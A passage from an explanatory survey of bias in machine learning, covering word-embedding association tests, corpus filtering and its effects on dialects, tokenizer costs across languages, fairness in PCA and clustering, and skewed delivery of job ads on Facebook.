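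The test can also miss biases, since it covers only the associations that somebody thinks to test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who does not think to check Indian surnames for caste. The paper describes a method that generates the tests automatically. In three public sets of vectors, the method found racial, gender, religious and age biases that crowdworkers largely recognised as common stereotypes.

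Gender stereotypes seem to vary little with the source of the text. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) found consistent gender stereotypes in more than 65 million words from books, films, television and the conversations of children and adults.

### Analogies and their critics

Bolukbasi and colleagues made the subject widely known with a different method, based on analogies between words. Subtracting one word vector from another gives a direction, and similar relationships often have similar directions. The direction from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen", so a program can use arithmetic to complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen". With vectors trained on Google News articles, the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

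To generate such analogies systematically, the researchers looked for pairs of words x and y that were fairly close together and had a high value of

cos(she − he, x − y)

Ten crowdworkers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five workers called 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

Malvina Nissim and colleagues objected in 2020 that standard analogy programs are not allowed to return any of the words in the question. When asked to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to", a program can't return "doctor", even if that is the closest word. Without the restriction, programs often returned "doctor". The formula above has a similar limitation. It ranks pairs of words by how closely their difference matches that between "she" and "he", but x and y must be different words, because otherwise their difference has no direction.

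The analogies are therefore weak evidence of how biased the vectors are. The objection doesn't apply to the association test, which has no such restriction. It also doesn't apply to another result from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who measured how far each occupation lay towards "she" or "he" and found a correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupation was.

### Do the associations describe the world?

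Some of these associations are fairly accurate. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the vectors linked 50 occupations to women and found a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with women's share of each name in the 1990 census was 0.84.

A correlation with real imbalances does not show that such vectors are accurate rather than biased. It mostly shows that the occupations are in roughly the right order, and it would be the same if the vectors doubled every imbalance. Some associations also have no facts to match, since no census can show that one group's names are more pleasant than another's.

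Even an accurate association can lead to unfair treatment. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses word vectors to rank the web pages of computer science students. Two pages differ only in their owners' names, John and Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, John's page ranks higher. Even if most programmers are men, that is no reason to rank Mary lower, because she is already known to study computer science.

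Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argue in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that prejudice is bias that can be identified only by its harmful consequences. If so, no algorithm could remove it without knowledge of the society concerned. Their results support this, since the same procedure produced a harmless association with flowers, an accurate one with occupations and a prejudiced one with names. Their claim that any AI that learns from human language will "inevitably" inherit prejudice goes beyond the evidence, which came from ready-made sets of English word vectors.

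### Women shown as younger than they are

A corpus can also distort the facts. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age because it can be checked against census data. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but women looked younger than men across the study's nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In Google Images, this was true across 3,434 social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker".

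The age gap between women and men also appeared in collections of celebrity photographs that record true ages, so it probably isn't only a result of people misjudging women's ages because of cosmetics or photo filters. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Those gaps may partly reflect whom film studios hire. The comparison with the census is also fairly coarse, because the data give age and gender together only for whole industries, not for single occupations.

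Language models contain the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the more strongly a social category was linked to men, the more strongly it was linked to old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories). Eight other language models gave similar results.

The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, especially older men. Men gained only about 0.04 points more than women per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years, and young women scored higher than young men. Because the experiment used a finished product, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the corpus and how much from later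 training.

Such images can also influence people. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants searched Google Images for an occupation, picked a picture and estimated the average age of people who do that work. Those who picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who picked one of a man. If beliefs like these affect what people write and publish, future corpora could contain the same distortion.

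### Images learned without labels

Image models can learn stereotypes without any labels, including ImageNet's insulting ones. In 2021, Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan adapted the word association test to two models trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. OpenAI's iGPT learns to predict the next pixel of a picture, and Google's SimCLR learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph.

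The models reproduced eight associations known from psychology, on topics ranging from flowers and insects to race and gender. Steed and Caliskan also gave iGPT photographs of faces and had it generate the bodies. About half of the women in the completed images wore a bikini or a low-cut top, while about four in ten of the men wore a suit or other work clothes. These proportions are rough because they come from only a few photographs.

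*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) points out that class labels can't explain such results, because the models never used them. But people still influenced what the models learned, because they chose which photographs to take and publish, and ImageNet's makers chose which words to search for.

### Chatbots that pass explicit tests

Today's chatbots go through further training that discourages prejudiced answers. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, the model correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

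The researchers then gave eight models an indirect test covering 21 stereotypes. A model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group terms, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. For science and the humanities, the score is

(share of the "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of the "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to girls and seven to boys. Five of the girls' subjects were humanities and five of the boys' were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, bias was consistent for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

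They also asked the models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Most models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

How much this matters in ordinary use is less clear. The word test has no neutral option, and a model could treat it as a puzzle whose expected solution is the well-known stereotype. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely resemble the word tests, which makes a correlation between the two more likely. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science. The study is good evidence that the associations survive later training and can affect forced choices, but it does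 not show how often they affect other answers.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. It compared answers with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
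|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores of the GPT and Claude models by more than two-thirds but had no clear effect on the other two. The GPT result is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing two different models.

Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for instance, often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "peace". Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, reasoning leads some models to apply what they learned about stereotypes in later training. The underlying associations may remain, and could affect answers in which the model doesn't detect a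 stereotype.

### Compression and clustering

Unsupervised methods can also treat groups unequally without learning any stereotype. Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the oldest, replaces many measurements with a few combinations of them. It can reduce a photograph of a face from thousands of pixels to a few dozen numbers, which a program can use to rebuild an approximate picture. PCA picks the combinations that give the smallest total squared error across all the rebuilt pictures.

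Suppose each person in two equal-sized groups is a point on a map. Members of group A differ only in their east-west position, with a variance of 4, and members of group B differ only in their north-south position, with a variance of 3. A program can keep only one number per person, their position along a single line.

| Line | Error for A | Error for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west (PCA's choice) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
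| North–south | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A slanted line | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

PCA keeps everything about group A and loses everything about group B, although neither group is scarce.

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found a milder version of this in a standard collection of news photographs. PCA rebuilt women's faces less accurately than men's, even when the researchers sampled both equally often. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (2019) explains that the gap remained because PCA minimises only the average error.

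Samadi and colleagues propose instead to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. A group's loss is its error under the shared compression minus its error under the best compression for that group alone. The subtraction is needed because one group may be harder to compress under any method, and making the other group's pictures worse would not help it. They prove that both groups have the same average loss in the best solution. Their algorithm achieves that loss but needs up to one extra number per picture.

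A minor technical choice can change which group is disadvantaged. *Closing the Gap in the Trade-off between Fair Representations and Accuracy* (2024) combined the word vectors of each Hindi legal document into one vector, then applied PCA. Averaging the word vectors led to lower error on average for documents about Hindus, while keeping the most extreme values instead led to lower error for documents about Muslims.

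Clustering, which sorts data into sets of similar items, has the same problem with averages. The k-means method places k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose a town is building one clinic on a road where 90 members of group A live at kilometre 0 and 10 members of group B live at kilometre 10. K-means would put the clinic at kilometre 1, one kilometre from group A and nine from group B. Minimising the larger of the two groups' average squared distances would put it at kilometre 5.

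Researchers also use a quite different definition of fairness in clustering, which Flavio Chierichetti and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires every cluster to contain a balanced mix of groups. This makes sense for dividing pupils between classes, where a method that sorted by similarity might separate them by race. But when assigning people to clinics, it could send some of them past the nearest clinic just to balance the groups.

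## How does pretraining disadvantage groups that are underrepresented in the corpus?

Some people's writing is far less likely to end up in the text a model learns from. A page is included only if someone writes it and puts it online, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) copies it, and the developer's filters keep it. A tokenizer then splits the text into the pieces that the model learns to predict.

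The reductions at these steps multiply. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population, but its members write half as much online as the average person and filters keep its pages at half the average rate. The group then supplies about 2.5% of the corpus. Because pretraining minimises the average error, such a small share has little influence on the model.

### Who writes the text

Developers have long relied on Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes who produces these texts. Most Wikipedia editors are men, and few come from rural areas. Of the ten people that English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents and one, Queen Victoria, is a woman. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In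 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Just 1% of the web domains in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, and the largest sources are British and American news organisations.

Crawling the whole web adds variety but doesn't remove the imbalance. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examines C4, an English corpus of 365 million pages that Google researchers made from a 2019 crawl. About 51% of the pages came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is probably smaller, because many websites use servers outside their own country.

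The mix of websites also affects what a corpus associates with a group. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model pretrained on C4 also linked "Jewish" to good qualities more often than "Arab" when it had to choose between people of two ethnicities. They did not retrain the model on a different mix of websites, so they could not establish that the corpus caused the difference in its answers.

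### Deleting pages that contain a listed word

To remove hateful and sexual content, C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This rule deleted about 8% of the pages still in the corpus but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues recreated the corpus without this rule and compared the two versions. They estimated which variety of English each page used with a program trained on 60 million tweets.

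| Estimated variety of English | Pages the word list removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The effect of any filter on a group's share of the corpus is

share after = share before × (group's survival rate / overall survival rate)

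The word list kept 58% of pages in African American English and about 92% of all pages. The dialect's share of pages ended at 0.07%, so it must have been about 0.11% before the list was applied. The list therefore made an already very scarce dialect much scarcer. Some of the earlier loss could come from other filters, such as a language detector that removed pages it scored as less than 99% likely to be in English. The program also classifies pages by dialect, not by author, so a Black journalist's article in Standard American English would probably count as White-aligned.

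A rule against offensive words can remove so much inoffensive text because one match is enough. If a listed word makes up a share q of someone's words, the chance that a page of n words contains it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A 500-word page has about a 5% chance of containing a listed word that appears once in 10,000 words, and a 39% chance if the word appears once in 1,000. A group's everyday vocabulary can therefore affect how many of its pages are removed. Like the keyword searches behind many hate-speech datasets, the list also caught reclaimed slurs and missed hateful pages that avoid the listed words.

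The list also removed pages about sexuality that were not obscene. When the researchers sorted 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into mainly sexual clusters, while other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

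Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the makers wanted to remove. Without a filter, a model would have learned about lesbians largely from pornography, which is also a representational harm. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering with word lists altogether. A filter that judged whole pages could in principle do better, but it would need its own examples of acceptable text.

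### Filters for quality

In 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3's training data with a classifier that had learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web text. The classifier gave each new page a probability of belonging with the selected sources rather than the random text. The developers treated a page's resemblance to those sources as a measure of its quality.

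Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. School newspapers are useful because they cover similar subjects and because census data describe the area around each school. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher.

Each factor had a small effect, but the effects add up. The average score rose by 1 percentage point with each doubling of local home values, and by the same amount with each 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. The researchers' coefficients imply a gap of about 11 points between a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, and a school of the same size in a fully rural county, where the figures are 20% and $200,000. However, all the factors together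 explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the researchers knew where each school was but not who wrote each article.

Subject matter made a larger difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A preference for political news over personal writing works against people who mostly write about their own lives, even though it isn't prejudice in itself.

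To test whether these articles really are better, the researchers compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality. The scores did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English exam, the question being answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. So the filter was mostly measuring genre and style. A developer who wants a model to write like a newspaper may have good reason to use it, but that is a narrower aim than selecting good text.

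The problem extends beyond GPT-3's filter, which is now old. *AboutMe* (2024) tested many filters that select for English or for quality on websites whose creators describe themselves, and found that removal rates differed by topic and by region of the world.

### Filters for pictures and captions

Developers of image models need pictures with accurate captions. They often select them using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into lists of numbers. If the two lists are similar enough, the developer keeps the pair. The makers of LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, used this method.

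In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues repeated the procedure on 12.8 million pairs from the DataComp collection, keeping the 30% whose pictures and captions CLIP scored as most similar. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than those mentioning other identities, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive content. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and passed 48% of the time. By the formula above, filtering would raise their share to about 57%. CLIP had learned from English captions, so it was poorly suited to judging whether a Thai caption was accurate.

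To study gender, the researchers ran face-recognition software on about 11,000 single-face pictures. There were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. They use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a group that is already scarce also loses a larger share of its data.

The pattern has exceptions. Among people under 20, pictures of girls and young women were more common than pictures of boys and young men, and more likely to pass the filter. Among older people, the filter removed pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Pictures of people the researchers' method classed as Asian passed least often, but pictures of those it classed as Black passed most often, ahead of those it classed as White. The filter also favoured captions that matched some stereotypes. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often if they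 also mentioned men, and captions containing "girl" or "queen" passed more often if they also mentioned women.

Software estimated the gender, age and race of the people in the pictures, and it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Captions may also differ in accuracy. If shops in rich countries write better image descriptions, even a perfect filter would keep more of their pictures. Hong and colleagues therefore show how the filter changed the dataset, but not how much of the change comes from bias in CLIP.

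### How text becomes tokens

The remaining text is then converted into tokens. The most popular method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text into a new token, until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens. Common English words end up as one token each, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 uses one token for the English word "you" and nine for a word for "you" in Shan, a language spoken in Myanmar.

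Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured this with 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. They define a language's premium as

premium = tokens for the translated sentence / tokens for the English sentence

GPT-4's tokenizer used about 1.5 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for the same text in English, 3 times as many for Arabic, 12 for Burmese and 15 for Shan. Splitting all text into bytes doesn't solve the problem, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. The same text takes more than four times as many bytes in Burmese as in Chinese.

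Companies usually charge by the token, so a high premium makes a model more expensive to use. Answers also take longer to generate, and less text fits into the context window, the amount a model can process at once. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) studied OpenAI's prices in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for worse results. These speakers also tended to live in places where people could least afford the service.

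*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenizers on 20 African languages. Every tokenizer used more tokens per word for each of these languages than for English.

| Language | Tokens per word relative to English, GPT-5 | Same ratio, Google's Gemma 4 | Words that fit in 128,000 GPT-5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 105,108 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 | 77,821 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.07 | 56,680 |
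| Amharic | 7.36 | 2.47 | 14,272 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.92 | 8.73 | 11,781 |

The script matters more than the language. Bambara in Latin letters has a ratio of 1.98 with GPT-5's tokenizer, less than a quarter of the ratio for N'Ko.

Somide treats these ratios as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, and calculates that a service costing $183,000 a year in English would cost $1.35 million in Amharic. This estimate is probably too high, because languages differ in how many words they need. Zulu, for example, uses one word where English uses several. Zulu's ratio per word is 2.26, but if a Zulu translation has 15 words for every 20 in English, it needs only about 1.7 times as many tokens. Petrov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole sentences.

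Much of the penalty depends on how developers design the tokenizer. Amharic's ratio is three times as high with GPT-5's tokenizer as with Gemma 4's. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary and trained on far more multilingual text, and the average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya fell from 9.26 to 3.24. Reducing the penalty need not increase token counts for English. The tokenizer in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) has the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but uses fewer tokens for 161 of 204 languages, including English. Its makers have not yet trained a model with it, so its effect on the quality of answers is unknown.

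### Does a worse tokenizer make a model less accurate?

When a tokenizer splits a language's words into many pieces, a model may cost more to use in that language and may also perform worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on 16 African languages. Accuracy was generally lower when words were split into more tokens, by up to 18.5 percentage points for each additional token per word, but the association was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons.

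Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic, which has a very high ratio, and only 37% in Wolof, which has a low one. Somide concludes that accuracy depends mainly on how much text in a language the model has learned from. That is plausible, but 15 languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant. A direct test would change the tokenizer while keeping the training text the same, which neither study did.

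### "The Dialect Tax"

Dialects of English share a script and most of their vocabulary, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between languages. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) uses texts that exist in both Standard American English and another dialect to look for unequal treatment at each stage of a language model.

The texts come from three collections. One pairs tweets in African American English with human rewrites in Standard American English. Another contains standard text converted by grammatical rules into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The third, ReDial, contains 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in standard and African American English.

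Tokenization accounts for a small difference. Across seven tokenizers, the tweets in African American English took 0.07 more tokens per word on average than their standard versions. In the rule-generated texts, Appalachian, African American and Chicano English took more tokens than the standard text, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. Yang notes that this order loosely follows the speakers' average incomes in the United States. That could easily be a coincidence, since there are only six dialects and the income figures are rough. For instance, texts in a dialect that leaves out small words will be shorter regardless of its speakers' incomes.

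The differences in accuracy are larger. These are the percentages of ReDial problems that each model solved when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
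| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored three points lower in African American English, which meant about a third more mistakes. The gap did not appear in every kind of task. On planning problems, Qwen 8B did better in African American English.

Yang tested whether the tokenizer causes the gap by giving nine smaller models the same problems split into single characters. If the usual tokens were the cause, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This is good evidence that the gap doesn't come from how the tokenizer splits a question when a model reads it. But the models were pretrained on ordinary tokens, so an uneven tokenizer could still have affected what they learned.

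Yang then looked at how pretrained models would learn from each dialect. Every text has a gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model. If a model learned mainly from meaning, the same problem written in two dialects should produce similar gradients. Yang compared the gradients using cosine similarity, which researchers also use to compare word vectors.

| Text compared with a problem in Standard American English | Average similarity of gradients |
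|---|---|
| A different problem in Standard American English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of its characters replaced at random | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of its characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |

Changing the dialect altered the gradient more than changing the problem did. All nine models also had higher loss on African American English. The average difference is equivalent to giving each correct token about 57% as much probability. Higher loss is expected for a dialect that makes up less than 0.1% of a corpus like C4.

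The gradient result suggests that what a model learns from text in one dialect may transfer poorly to the other. It does not mean that models fail to recognise the shared meaning. A gradient reflects everything a model would have to change to predict a text, including spelling and grammar, which two standard problems from one benchmark share along with a format.

A reward model used in later training could in principle correct such differences. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to each problem, with the question written in either standard or African American English. On average, they scored the answer higher after the standard English question in programming, but after the African American English question in logic and planning. There was no clear difference in mathematics. All the effects were small, and a preference that changes direction with the task is unlikely to cancel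 a consistent gap in accuracy.

The study's results for Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English depend entirely on rule-generated text, which may exaggerate some features of a dialect and omit others. Yang used a separate model to check that paired texts had the same meaning, but only for the tweets and the rule-generated texts. If the people who rewrote the ReDial problems made some of them less clear, that would explain part of the accuracy gap. This is worth checking because African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while randomly damaging or translating the standard text lowered it by at most 1.2.

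Yang also didn't train any models. The study found differences at several stages, but it can't show that differences at one stage cause those at the next, or confirm the paper's conclusion that they accumulate. Testing this would require pretraining two models on corpora that differ only in how much of a dialect they contain.

### When models write the corpus

Much new text on the web comes from models, and future corpora will include it. Corpora already included machine-generated text in 2019. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, which machine-translates patents in other languages. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, although some applicants may have supplied their own translations.

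Model-written text can make rare patterns rarer, partly by chance. If one page in 1,000 is in a certain dialect, a model that perfectly imitates the corpus and writes 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of producing none in that dialect. If that happens, a second model trained only on those pages could not learn the dialect.

Developers also often set models to favour likely words, which makes their output more reliable. Suppose 10% of writers use one form of a phrase and 90% use another. A common setting, a temperature of 0.5, squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The model then uses the rarer form 1.2% of the time. If a second model learns only from that model's text and uses the same setting, the figure falls to 0.015%.

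These calculations assume that model-written text replaces human text. If half of each new corpus still comes from people who use the rarer form 10% of the time, that form doesn't disappear, but its share of the corpus settles at about 5%, half its share in human text.

Experiments support the basic mechanism. In 2024, Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot studied series of models, each trained partly on the outputs of earlier ones. They found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the original data were unbiased. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not steadily deteriorate if developers kept the original data and added model-written data to it. Both teams worked under controlled conditions, so their results do not measure how much dialect or minority-language text real corpora have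 lost.

Developers can also use models to generate data that improves a group's representation, as Wyllie and colleagues propose. But a model trained on few examples of a dialect may produce a caricature of it, which later models may learn as the real dialect.

### Corpora that communities build

Researchers can instead collect text from the people who speak a language. The best-known example is Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages. In a 2020 project, its members, many without formal training in the field, chose and translated texts, trained translation models and judged the results. They produced benchmarks for more than 30 languages. In 2022, a team led by David Adelani released translated news in 16 African languages and found that a few thousand good translations could considerably improve a large pretrained model.

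Speakers of a language can also find faults in its data that outsiders miss. In 2021, Julia Kreutzer, Isaac Caswell and colleagues asked volunteers who together spoke dozens of languages to inspect samples from five large multilingual collections. At least 15 of the single-language corpora contained no usable text, so a developer who only counted files would have wrongly believed that these languages were represented.

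Some communities also want to control how others use their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days through a competition and used it to build its own speech recognition system. It shares the recordings only under a licence that requires projects to benefit Māori people. The licence protects the community from companies that would use the recordings to build products and sell them back to it, but it keeps the recordings out of most general-purpose models.

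These collections are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens. Like Howard University's recordings of African American English, they would hardly change the average error if a developer simply mixed them in. They have been more useful for testing models and for training them further on a particular language. Further training helps most when the model learned something about the language in pretraining, which depends on how much text in that language the crawlers found and the filters kept.

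## How do rewards and environments bias reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learner gathers much of its data through its own actions, whereas a pretraining corpus is complete before training starts. If a system stops showing a job ad to older women, it collects no more data on whether they would click on it.

### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state s is what the learner can observe about the situation, and the action a is what it does. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that this action leads to a new state s′. The other two parts are the reward and the discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for only 35% of its value, so the learner may neglect harm that appears slowly. Many methods work by estimating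 the value of each action:

Q*(s, a) = expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on

In a ride-hailing app, the state might be the positions of cars and waiting passengers, the action might be sending a particular car, and the reward might be the fare minus costs. Bias can enter at four points.

| Entry point | What goes wrong | Example in the app |
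|---|---|---|
| What the reward counts | It leaves out something that matters more to one group | Wheelchair users take longer to board, so a reward for fares per hour favours other passengers |
| What the state records | It hides a difference that calls for another action | The app doesn't record who needs a ramp, so it sends cars without one |
| How the environment responds | The same action has worse results for one group | Drivers cancel more often on passengers with African American names |
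| On whom the learner explores | It rarely tries an action for one group | The app seldom sends cars to a poor district, so it never learns how many people there would pay |

The cancellations are a documented problem, which Yanbo Ge and colleagues reported in 2016. The other three examples are invented.

### Job ads and the price of a click

When someone opens a page on Facebook, the platform holds an auction among the ads that could appear there. It weighs each advertiser's bid and the predicted chance that the user will respond. Facebook's owner, Meta, doesn't publish the full details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the system is strictly reinforcement learning. But it has the same structure, because it acts by showing ads and adjusts to get more clicks for less money.

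For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, aimed at all adults. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Among people aged 35 to 44, the ad got 45% more views from men than from women. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of views against 0.131%), so the algorithm had not simply learned that women weren't interested. The gap was also unrelated to national measures of women's education and employment.

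The remaining explanation was price. The researchers' separate data showed that ads cost more to show to women, especially at the ages where the gap was largest. Women make many household purchases, so other advertisers bid more to show them ads.

Suppose the careers advertiser bids 20 cents per click. At the click rates above, 1,000 views are worth 26 cents if the viewers are men and 33 cents if they are women. If a shampoo company offers 20 cents for 1,000 views by men and 50 cents for 1,000 by women, men will see the careers ad and women will see the shampoo ad, even though women are more likely to click on the careers ad. The reward depends on clicks and cost, not on whether both sexes learned about the careers.

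Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't observe the auctions, so they reached their explanation by ruling out alternatives. Similar ads on three other platforms also reached more men, which supports their explanation. When they tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the ad because US law forbids aiming a job ad at one sex.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) found an effect of price too. Identical ads reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one. It also found large differences that price can't explain. Ads for 11 kinds of job ran at the same time, with the same budget and aimed at the same people, so every ad faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket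 cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

These differences seem to come from Facebook's predictions about who would find an ad relevant. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures almost fully transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the target audience was all US users, men still made up 58% of the people shown the "masculine" squares and 44% of those shown the "feminine" ones. Users' reactions to the pictures couldn't have caused this difference, so software must have classified the pictures.

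The system is meant to match ads to interests, and few people would object that ads for country music albums reached mostly White users. With job ads, the same matching can keep people from hearing about openings they would have wanted. Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe only the ads they ran, not job ads in general.

### Meta's use of reinforcement learning against skewed delivery

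In 2022, Meta settled a US government case about discrimination in housing ads by agreeing to build a corrective system. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result, the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see an ad with the people eligible to see it, using

variance = ½ Σ |group's share of the ad's views − group's eligible share|

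If men should receive 50% of the views but receive 40%, the variance is 10%. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

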